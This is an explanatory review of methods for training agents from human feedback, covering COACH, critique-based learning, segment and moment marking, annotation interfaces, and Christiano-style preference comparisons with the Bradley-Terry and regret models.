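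If a score labels a move as correct or incorrect, it should not depend on what the agent usually does, so a beginner and an expert should get the same score for the same move. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people score this way.

In one experiment, participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking through green ones. They scored each step on a slider from −50, for a mild electric shock, to 50, for praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw a good dog avoid them by the shortest route, and some saw a dog avoid them by a longer route. In the third and last round,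 every dog took the longer route.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Same detour | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

On average, people gave the same step a positive score if the dog had performed worse before and a negative score otherwise, which a fixed label of correctness can't explain.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a score is closer to the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than what the agent would do on average:

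*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the long-term reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy. *V* is the long-term reward from following the current policy from *s* onward. Suppose that walking through the green is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest route 3. The detour's advantage, *Q* − *V*, is about 2 − 1 = 1 for a dog that nearly always walks through the green, about 2 − 3 = −1 for one that nearly always takes the shortest route, and zero for one that always takes the detour.

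The last value doesn't match the experiment, in which people who had seen the detour twice before gave it a clearly negative score. Their scores were, if anything, lower than those from people whose dog had got worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been losing patience with a dog that ignored two rounds of criticism, or judging it against the instruction to be as fast as possible. The study is good evidence that scores depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

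Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the score to adjust the policy directly and builds no feedback model. It belongs to a family of methods called actor-critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is normally a second learned model that estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the trainer takes the critic's place. After each score *f*, the agent changes the policy's adjustable numbers *θ* by

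Δ*θ* = *α* × *f* × ∇*π*(*s*, *a*) ÷ *π*(*s*, *a*)

Here *π*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and *α* is the step size. ∇ gives the direction of change in *θ* that raises this probability fastest. A positive score moves the policy in that direction, and a negative score moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the probability gives rare actions a larger push, which compensates for the trainer scoring them less often.

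For example, a robot in front of a ball can stop or drive on, and at first does each half the time. A common type of policy turns a preference number for each action into a probability. With a step size of 0.5, one score of +1 for stopping raises the chance of stopping to 62%, while a score of −1 instead lowers it to 38%.

If the scores equal the advantage, the algorithm converges to a policy that no small change can improve. It still does so if the scores are too high or too low, as long as the error is the same for every action in a given state. A trainer who adds some encouragement to every score therefore does no harm on average, although in a short session this may still push the agent towards whatever it tried first. However, a trainer can't see the agent's policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

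MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer scored it using a games controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the robot applied each score to the action it had taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. The weight halved about every half second for +1 and −1 but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions.

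The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple reactions, such as following a pink ball or backing away from it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately to do the same with a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used luring, a method from animal training. The robot learned to follow the ball, followed it to the cylinder, and received +4 on arrival. After that it went to the cylinder without the ball.

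TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. The only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved and used stronger scores for larger improvements. COACH was built for this style of training, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would do with trainers who score differently.

### When the trainer stops praising

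MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers normally reduce praise as a skill improves. Many people do this without being told. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier work in which users stopped rewarding an agent once it seemed to have learned its task. Tiredness could have the same effect. The habit isn't universal, since the cake-baking participants scored more as training went on, but an algorithm for use with ordinary trainers has to allow for it.

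Suppose the trainer praises the robot in front of the ball once for driving on, but then decides that it should stop. The trainer praises it three times for stopping and, once the robot seems to have learned, says nothing more. The table shows what happens over the next three stops. For the first reading, the agent moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new reward, as Sophie did, and counts silence as a reward of zero. The estimates leave out later rewards to keep the sums short. The trainer's consistency is 0.8, and the COACH step size is 0.5.

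| Reading of a score | After the praise | After three stops in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | stop 0.66, drive on 0.30 | stop 0.23, drive on 0.30 |
| Correctness | stop 0.98, drive on 0.80 | no change |
| Advantage | 72% chance of stopping | no change |

The agent that treats scores as rewards unlearns stopping once the trainer no longer praises it. Each unpraised stop lowers the agent's estimate of the value of stopping, and after the third it prefers to drive on. The trainer then has to praise stopping again or criticise driving on. The agent will keep stopping without praise only once every alternative has a value below zero.

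With correctness labels, the robot keeps the skill because silence adds no new label. If the robot instead treated silence as a "wrong" label, three silent stops would cancel the three "right" labels, and it would again prefer to drive on.

In COACH, the robot keeps the skill when the trainer goes silent because a score of zero leaves the policy unchanged. The theory also predicts this silence, because once the robot always stops, stopping is no better than what it usually does and so has an advantage of zero.

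TAMER skips unscored steps, so it also keeps what it has learned when the trainer stops giving scores, but it can unlearn a skill if the praise becomes weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on the TurtleBot. They used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the prediction for staying still fell below the one for moving. In COACH, any positive score, however small, makes the action more likely.

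A trainer who raises the standard causes a different problem. Suppose the trainer praises the dog's detour five times and then, once the dog is ready to learn the shortest route, starts criticising it. With correctness labels, the first five criticisms only cancel the praise, and the detour is not judged more likely wrong than right until the sixth. COACH makes the detour less likely after the first criticism, but it responds just as quickly to a criticism given by mistake, which five earlier "right" labels would outweigh.

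No single interpretation of scores suits every trainer. Zhang and colleagues report that in MacGlashan and colleagues' tests with simulated feedback, each algorithm's convergence depended critically on whether the scores followed the pattern it was designed for. They suggest that an agent could instead infer during training how its trainer uses scores, and adapt.

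## Marking the good and bad parts of a recorded trajectory

Critique in the narrow sense means marking a recording, so the trainer doesn't have to keep up with a live agent. Because each mark points to a place in the recording, the agent doesn't need a model of the trainer's reaction time, but the trainer has to find the right place to mark.

### Practice and critique in turns

*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) presents a system of this kind for battles in the strategy game Wargus. The agent controls five soldiers against five enemies. Several times per battle, it picks a target for each soldier from the ten units on the map, including its own. With so many units acting at once, a trainer would find it difficult to give live scores or demonstrations.

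Training alternates between two stages. In the critique stage, the trainer watches a battle, pauses it, scrolls back and forth and marks actions as good or bad. The trainer can mark any action that was available at that moment, including ones the agent didn't take. In the practice stage, the agent fights ten more battles alone, with a programmed reward for the damage it inflicts and a penalty for the damage it suffers.

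The agent then looks for the policy with the highest value of

*J* = *λU* − (1 − *λ*)*L*

*U* is the total reward the policy can expect, estimated from the practice battles. Many of these come from older policies, so the agent gives a battle twice the weight if the new policy would be twice as likely to produce it as the old one. *L* measures how far the policy disagrees with the trainer's marks. *λ* sets the balance between the two, from 0, where the agent learns only from the trainer's marks, to 1, where it learns only from practice.

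Defining *L* takes some care, because several actions may be equally good and trainers rarely mark them all. Judah and colleagues assume that the trainer has a set of acceptable actions in mind for each state, and that the policy may choose any of them. They also assume that the marks contain no errors and that an unmarked action has an even chance of being acceptable. Apart from a constant, this gives

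*L* = −Σ log(1 + *π*(good) − *π*(bad))

The sum runs over all states with marks. *π*(good) is the probability that the policy takes one of the actions marked good in that state, and *π*(bad) is the probability that it takes one marked bad.

Suppose a soldier attacks a weak enemy with probability 0.2, an ally with probability 0.5 and other units the rest of the time. The trainer marks the first action as good and the second as bad. This state adds −log(0.7), or 0.36, to *L*. A policy that attacks the weak enemy with probability 0.6 and the ally with probability 0.1 lowers this to −0.41. If the trainer also marks attacking a second enemy as good, the policy can divide its attacks between the two enemies in any proportion, because *L* depends only on their combined probability.

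The best value of *λ* varied widely with the trainer and the quality of the marks, so Judah and colleagues had the agent find it by trial. After each practice stage, the agent works out the best policy for each of 11 values of *λ* from 0 to 1, runs each policy in several battles and keeps the most successful. This gives some protection against misleading marks, because a value close to 1 will perform best when the marks are poor. Choosing *λ* this way requires a programmed reward.

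### What ten trainers achieved

Ten people new to the system, six with a computer science background, each trained two agents on different maps. One agent learned only from the trainer's marks, in a 30-minute session. The other also practised, and its session lasted 60 minutes because the trainer had to wait three to seven minutes for each practice stage. The score is the winning side's remaining hit points, counted as negative if the agent lost.

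| Score | Trainers who reached it with marks alone | Trainers who reached it with marks and practice |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

After 500 battles, an agent that only practised scored −7.4 on one map and 12.1 on the other. Most trainers got much better results in an hour or less.

Adding practice made the results slightly worse. Most trainers gave nearly twice as many marks to the agent that did not practice, perhaps because they could see the effect of each mark almost at once. After some practice stages, the practicing agent had a poor policy that did not seem to reflect earlier marks, which frustrated its trainers. Judah and colleagues think the practice stages were too short to make up for the smaller number of marks.

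One experiment tested practice without the waiting by letting agents practise for 100 battles using the marks from the combined system's best and worst trainers on each map.

| Source of marks | Number of marks | Score before practice | Score after 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, no trainer | 0 | −230.9 | −79.2 |
| Map 1, trainer A | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 |
| Map 1, trainer B | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 |
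| Map 2, no trainer | 0 | −210.9 | −33.7 |
| Map 2, trainer C | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 |
| Map 2, trainer D | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 |

Practice helped here, especially where the marks alone had produced a losing policy. More marks were not always more useful. On the first map, 33 marks from one trainer helped the agent far more than 115 from another. When the agent had three quarters of trainer B's marks instead of half, its score before practice fell from −86 to −130, possibly because some of the extra marks were mistakes.

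### Marks as evidence about a reward function

Judah and colleagues' agent learns partly from the game's reward. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum (2018) use marks to infer a reward function when the task doesn't come with one. In their method, ARC, the trainer cuts a trajectory at a few points and labels each segment good or bad, and every action in the segment gets that label.

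The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each reward function the trainer might have in mind. If the trainer's reward function is *R*, the agent assumes that an action deserves the label "good" with probability

*P*(good) = *e*^(*αQ*) ÷ *Z*

*Q* is the long-term reward of the action under *R*, and *α* is how much the agent trusts the labels. *Z* is the sum of *e*^(*αQ*) over all actions available in that state. The probability of "bad" is 1 − *P*(good).

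Suppose a robot is placing a cup and considers two reward functions equally likely. One favours the left side of a plate and the other favours the right. The robot moves left. The formula gives this move a 70% chance of being good under the first function and 10% under the second. If the trainer labels the move good, the odds become 7 to 1 in favour of the first function, and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the trainer labels it bad, the odds become 1 to 3, and the probability falls from 50% to 25%. Praise therefore shifts the robot's belief more than criticism. Cui and Niekum expect this in most tasks, because a state usually has more wrong actions than right ones.

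ARC also chooses which trajectory the trainer will critique. It samples reward functions from its current belief, works out the best policy for each and uses these policies to generate candidate trajectories. For each candidate, it estimates how much the trainer's labels would change its belief. An unexpected label would change the belief a lot but is unlikely, so ARC weights each change by the label's probability. The trainer then sees the candidate with the largest expected change. Cui and Niekum generate trajectories from whole policies because trajectories built one informative action at a time might wander back and forth, which people find hard to judge.

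In tests on small grids, an average of two cuts was enough to label a trajectory of eight actions. Cui and Niekum compared ARC with an older method that asks the trainer for the right action in eight separate states. The older method learned more per round at first, but ARC had nearly caught up after 12 rounds. ARC learned more for the same labelling effort, though Cui and Niekum assumed that effort instead of measuring it. They counted each cut, label and demonstrated action as one unit of effort, and counted watching the trajectory and looking for where to cut as none. The trainer was a program that knew the best policy, and they left tests with people for later.

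ARC is also slow because it has to re-estimate its belief twice for every action in every candidate trajectory. A faster method in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learned less from each trajectory but was more practical for real-time use.

### What a mark adds to a single verdict

A trainer could avoid the effort of marking parts of a trajectory by giving one verdict on the whole. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analysed what the agent loses by this. In their model, the trainer gives a thumbs-up with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* is the total reward of whatever the trainer is judging.

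Suppose a trajectory has four parts, each worth 2, and a mistake lowers one of them to 1. The chance of a thumbs-up for the whole trajectory falls from 99.97% to 99.91%, so the agent would need thousands of verdicts to detect the difference. If the trainer judges the parts separately, the chance for the faulty part falls from 88% to 73%, and the agent also learns which part was faulty.

Du and colleagues proved bounds on the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses while it is still learning. With good-or-bad verdicts, the bound for their algorithm contains the factor

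exp(*Hr* ÷ 2*m*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *r* the largest possible reward per step and *m* the number of segments. If *Hr* is 10, this factor is about 148 for one verdict, 12 for two segments and 2.7 for five. They also proved that no algorithm can escape this kind of exponential dependence.

Dividing the trajectory helps little if the trainer instead reports a numerical sum of rewards. The mistake above lowers the sum by 1 whether the trainer scores the part containing it or the whole trajectory, and over many trajectories the agent can work out which actions lower the sum.

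The trainer in this model doesn't have to locate anything, because the trajectory is cut beforehand into segments of equal length. These cuts can fall in the middle of a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory to segments of different lengths, where both the number and the position of the cuts may affect learning.

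### Finding where a fault begins

When trainers choose the segment boundaries themselves, they have to decide where each fault begins and ends. If a robot grips a cup badly and drops it three seconds later, the trainer could start the bad segment at the drop, at the grip or at the clumsy approach before the grip.

Written logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents give some evidence of how hard this is. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts look for the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with experience of such systems agreed less about the step where a failure began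 (0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about which agent was responsible (0.72). A robot video is probably quicker to judge than these logs, since the experts in the first study sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agents to find the error.

*Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024) combines less precise marks with a comparison. The trainer picks the better of two clips and then marks the time steps that mattered for the choice. Training makes the predictions of the agent's reward model more sensitive to small changes in the state and action at the marked steps and less sensitive at the others, so that the model bases its predictions on the moments that mattered to the trainer.

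Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots, using 700 comparisons for each. On all three robots, average performance during training was higher with the marks, but the difference was conclusive only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The agents eventually reached the same level with or without the marks.

The trainer in these tests was a program that took its preferences from the task's true reward and marked the steps that an analysis found had most influenced an already trained policy. People might mark quite different steps. Karalus accepts that marking takes more mental effort than only making a choice, but argues that faster learning reduces the total number of choices. The experiment could not test whether this saving outweighs the extra effort.

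### Letting judges choose the moments

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) collected marks from people on a far larger scale. The agent operated in a simulated playhouse, where a person asked it questions and gave it instructions, such as to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. Afterwards, human raters skimmed five-minute recordings and clicked wherever they saw progress or a mistake. Picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress, while picking up another object counted as a mistake.

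The raters chose which moments to mark. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings, an average of 14 per recording. Two open-ended conversations in different rooms were too dissimilar to compare, so the team decided against asking raters which of two recordings was better.

A rater clicks on a single moment, so there is no need to find where a fault begins and ends. The feedback model gives each moment a value *U* for everything that has happened so far. It learns from pairs of moments in the same recording:

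- if only positive marks lie between the two moments, *U* should be higher at the later one;
- if only negative marks lie between them, *U* should be lower at the later one;
- if there are no marks between them, *U* should stay the same;
- if there are marks of both kinds, the model ignores the pair.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in *U*. This method should tolerate some imprecision in the marks, because a click that comes a second late still falls between most of the same pairs. The Interactive Agents Team also tried a model that predicted at each moment whether a rater would click. Agents trained with it did significantly worse.

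The agent first learned by imitating people, and training on the marks then improved it. When people gave it live instructions and questions, they judged 89% of the interactions successful, which was 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. In a test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent that had only imitated people.

However, judgements of single moments can be short-sighted. The team warns that an agent may avoid a step that raters often mark as a mistake, even when the agent can't reach the goal without it, as with backing up in Mountain Car.

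### Making marks cheaper

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, timed people as they marked robot videos. Their reward model estimates how much of a task, such as assembling a model aeroplane, a robot has completed at each moment. To find a practical way to collect training data, they compared four interfaces, using 100 trajectories and 12 annotators. With the first, annotators scored the robot's progress directly in numbers. With the other three, they marked the boundaries between subtasks, the periods of poor execution, or both. Two reviewers checked each annotation and accepted it if it followed the instructions and needed no revision.

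| What annotators provided | Minutes per minute of video | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| Periods of poor execution | 1.4 | 90% |
| Subtask boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
| Boundaries and periods of poor execution | 1.5 | 90% |

Marking both boundaries and poor execution took 42% less time than numerical scoring, and reviewers accepted more of the results. It took only slightly longer than marking poor execution alone, presumably because annotators could do both in one viewing. If annotators watched at normal speed, viewing took one minute with either method, and the rest of the work took 1.6 minutes with scoring and 0.5 with marking.

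Annotators save this time because they no longer have to turn what they see into a number. They mark execution as "suboptimal" if, for example, the robot holds a screw at the wrong angle, and as "regressed" if it drops the screw. They leave normal execution unmarked. A program then uses fixed rules to convert the marks into a progress curve.

The aeroplane assembly has nine subtasks, each worth one ninth of the total. In one example, the robot has finished six and starts to insert a screw. Over the next eight seconds, the curve climbs from 0.67 to 0.76. When the robot drops the screw, the curve falls back to 0.67, the credit for the six finished subtasks. It stays there while the robot picks up a drill, puts it back and returns to the screw, then rises to 0.78 as the robot completes the insertion. The annotator only has to mark the subtask's boundaries, whether it succeeded, and the period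 between the drop and the recovery.

Subtask boundaries took the least effort to mark, but they would not show the dropped screw. Cao and colleagues note that boundaries alone are enough for recordings in which nothing goes wrong.

Marking boundaries can also be slow. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five annotators labelled recordings of a robot folding towels. Each labelled 100 samples in eight hours when locating the boundaries between subtasks, and 250 when judging only whether the robot was making progress, going backwards or standing still. The point where one fold ends and the next begins may be harder to see than whether a screw is in place. The two studies suggest that people work faster when they choose between a few categories than when they have to supply a number or an exact time that is hard to see.

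Marks that take less effort from the trainer can mean more work for the system's designers. For the screw task, Cao and colleagues analysed more than 20 trials, including deliberate failures, to decide how much progress to credit to an interrupted attempt. Someone also has to divide each task into subtasks.

The Grana study measured time and whether annotations followed the instructions, but not mental effort, and people who have tried several kinds of feedback have found selecting part of a trajectory the hardest. The study also does not show whether the quicker marks train a better model than numerical scores, because Cao and colleagues did not train a model on the annotators' scores for comparison. Training an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on the converted marks did improve it. On the aeroplane task, it rated a well-executed moment above a poor one 84% of the time, up from 64% with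 its original training targets.

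## Learning from comparisons of two clips

A trainer comparing two clips only has to press a key to pick the better one, without scoring either clip or finding the moment where a fault begins. The agent learns which clip was better, but not by how much or why. The method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 builds a reward function from these comparisons, and most later work keeps its assumption about how people choose.

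### Three processes at once

The method runs three training processes in parallel. The first trains the policy on rewards from a reward model, which predicts a reward for each state and action. The second shows the trainer pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories, and the third refits the reward model. Because the rewards keep changing while the agent learns, the researchers chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that tolerate such changes.

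Trainers answer most often at the beginning. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed the random movements of an untrained policy, and the rate of questions then fell during training. The questions should not stop too early. In one test, a program standing in for the trainer answered all its questions at the start. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, and kept the same volley going endlessly, because the reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

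### From an answer to a reward

The reward model produces numbers, while the trainer produces choices. To connect them, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the steps of each clip, then

*P*(trainer prefers clip 1) = *e*^*R*₁ ÷ (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂)

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

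Suppose clip 1 shows the robot arm moving towards the button and clip 2 shows it circling overhead, with predicted sums of 2.0 and 1.0. The formula gives clip 1 a probability of 0.73. At a difference of 10, it would expect the opposite answer only once in about 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the choice. The assumption that 10% of answers are random allows for this, and it changes the probability to

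0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

The reward model learns by reducing its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the trainer's actual answer. A tie counts as half an answer for each clip. With the unrounded probabilities of 0.708 and 0.292, the losses are:

| Trainer's answer | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | −ln 0.708 | 0.35 |
| Clip 2 | −ln 0.292 | 1.23 |
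| Tie | half of each loss above | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | the program leaves the pair out | none |

If the trainer picks clip 2, the large loss raises the predictions for clip 2 and lowers those for clip 1. A tie moves the two sums of predictions closer together. The allowance for random answers limits the effect of a mistaken answer. When the sums differ by 10, an unexpected answer produces a loss of about 3 instead of 10.

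The trainer's choice between two clips doesn't show which steps mattered, so training raises the predicted reward for every step in the preferred clip and lowers it for every step in the other. These changes roughly cancel for behaviour that occurs equally often in both clips. Over many pairs, the predicted reward rises for whatever appears more often in the preferred clips. But training only tests the sum of the predictions over each clip, while the agent uses the prediction for each step. *PAWS* reports that this mismatch severely harms credit assignment, and its method updates the policy from whole clips.

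Christiano and colleagues usually trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward was the average of the models' normalised predictions. Disagreement among the three determined which clips the trainer saw next.

### What the answers leave open

The two clips have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probability. If each clip has 25 steps and every reward rises by 1, the sums in the example become 27 and 26, and the probability is still 0.73. Zero therefore can't be located by collecting more answers from the trainer. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

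Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every episode has the same length, because every trajectory gains or loses the same amount. In a task that ends at a goal, it can reverse the agent's aim. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that loses one point for every step until it arrives. If the reward per step shifts from −1 to +1, the robot does best by never arriving. The same problem arises when trainers give too much praise.

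Christiano and colleagues avoided this by making all episodes the same length, though they gave a different reason. An episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, and they wanted the agent to learn this from people. Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing zero point is part of why fixed-length episodes became common.

Comparisons from a perfectly consistent trainer also don't show how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 points, and a gamble is equally likely to lose 10 points or win a prize. If the prize is 11 points, the agent should gamble, since the average result is +0.5. If it is 9, the average is −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A trainer who always picks the clip with more reward gives the same answers in both cases, ranking winning above safety and safety above losing. In principle, a trainer who sometimes wavers reveals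 more, because the frequency of each answer depends on the difference in reward.

### The first experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it to measure performance. They also taught agents three new behaviours that had no programmed reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
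|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed almost level for much of the time |

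The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. At the contractors' average pace of three to five seconds per answer, 700 answers took roughly 35 to 60 minutes. A person has to answer every 3.3 seconds to give 5,500 answers in the reported maximum of five hours, which is near the fast end of that range. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours' work cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

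The researchers chose the clip length based on how long people took to judge. With very short clips, people spent a while just working out what was happening. With longer ones, judging time rose roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. Single frames did much worse in the robot tasks, and matching the clip results with them would have taken significantly more comparisons.

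Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. In the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers worked better, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of program answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer program answers. The researchers suggest human error, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work as possible reasons for the weaker results.

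Two games show how much the trainer's view of a clip matters. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the true reward. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one trained on the true reward with the same type of algorithm. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the agent trained by people never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the short clips may have been confusing and hard to judge. When the program judged the clips instead, the agent eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method can work on this game.

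These comparisons are rough, because each result with human answers comes from a single training run. Members of the research team also judged the clips for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The robot tasks also left out the usual reward's penalty for using too much force at the joints, because a person watching a clip can't see that force.

Another test replaced the program's choices with the true total reward of each clip. The robots learned much better from the choices, probably because the totals varied widely and were hard to predict. In the games, neither choices nor totals were consistently better. The test used perfect scores, so it did not measure how useful people's imperfect scores would be.

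### What a preference expresses

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues use it, assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people also consider where a clip begins and ends, and how good the agent's decisions were.

Suppose the robot that loses a point per step starts five steps from its goal. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, though most people would presumably choose the first.

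Knox and colleagues replace the sum with regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best available behaviour. If each action has a predictable result,

regret = *V*\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + *V*\*(end))

*V*\* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a given state onward.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the clip | −2 | −2 |
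| *V*\* at the start | −5 | −5 |
| *V*\* at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If negative regret replaces the sums in the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of preferring the first clip rises to 98%.

The two theories can also favour different clips. In one clip, a car races towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second car has lost points for the scrape, so the sum favours the first clip, while regret favours the second. When luck is involved, the general form of regret depends on the decision and not the outcome, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the clip shows the ticket winning.

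Knox and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Participants learned that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and most moves cost a dollar or two. They then compared pairs of short routes. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Theory of how people choose | Average loss |
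|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's answers slightly better than the sum of rewards did, but many of the answers fit neither theory closely. Regret's loss of 0.57 means it gave people's answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the sum of rewards and 50% for a coin toss.

The choice of theory mattered more when there were few preferences. With about 180 or more, both theories led to rewards that produced near-optimal driving, but with roughly 20 to 90, regret did so more often. The researchers had even collected some of the pairs to help the sum-of-rewards model, which did worse than random driving without them.

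Regret requires the trainer to recognise the best behaviour, but a trainer may not know it, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O*. They propose that people add up the rewards in the clip and then estimate how the agent they are watching would carry on. This still favours a robot that approaches its goal, and the trainer only has to extrapolate from the clip. The shorter the clip, the more the judgement depends on this estimate. They derive an error bound in which clips can be too short or too long, and a small experiment agreed with it.

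The delivery game partly addresses the objection. Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out, and regret still predicted the participants' answers better. But the participants had learned exactly what everything in the game was worth, and a trainer in a new task may not have decided that yet.

People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game and asked some participants "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" This moved their answers towards the sum of rewards by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but the shift was not statistically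 significant. Each group had only nine people. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people per group, showing either the sums or the regrets next to the paths clearly moved answers towards the numbers shown.

Without such influence, people seem to lean towards regret. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to compare sums of rewards and then had them judge a different game. The sum-of-rewards theory still fitted their answers less well than regret fitted the answers of ten others who had not been taught this.

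The instructions in the 2017 experiments resembled the question about immediate outcomes. Contractors had to pick the clip in which better things happened and "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For the Atari games, they also had to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Their answers may therefore have fitted the sum of rewards better than the delivery-game participants' answers did. However, these instructions would not suit tasks whose important consequences come after the clip ends.

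*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare clips by regret but the algorithm treats their answers as based on sums of rewards. Negative regret is a sum of advantages measured against the best policy, which suggests that the "reward" the algorithm fits to each action is that action's advantage. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has less. An agent could therefore take the action with the highest fitted reward, as in TAMER, without adding up future rewards. If the algorithm instead shifts the fitted rewards to average zero and adds them up, good actions become worth more than zero, and in a task of variable length the agent may again gain by not finishing.

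### When a new agent learns from an old reward

A learned reward function would be more valuable if it could train other agents later, without new human judgements. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether it can in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained an agent and a reward model together from comparisons, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

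On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the new agents could fail even when the original had done well. The researchers varied how long the original agent practised but kept the number of comparisons the same. The original agents ran better after 8 million steps of practice than after 1 million, but the new agents trained on their rewards did worse.

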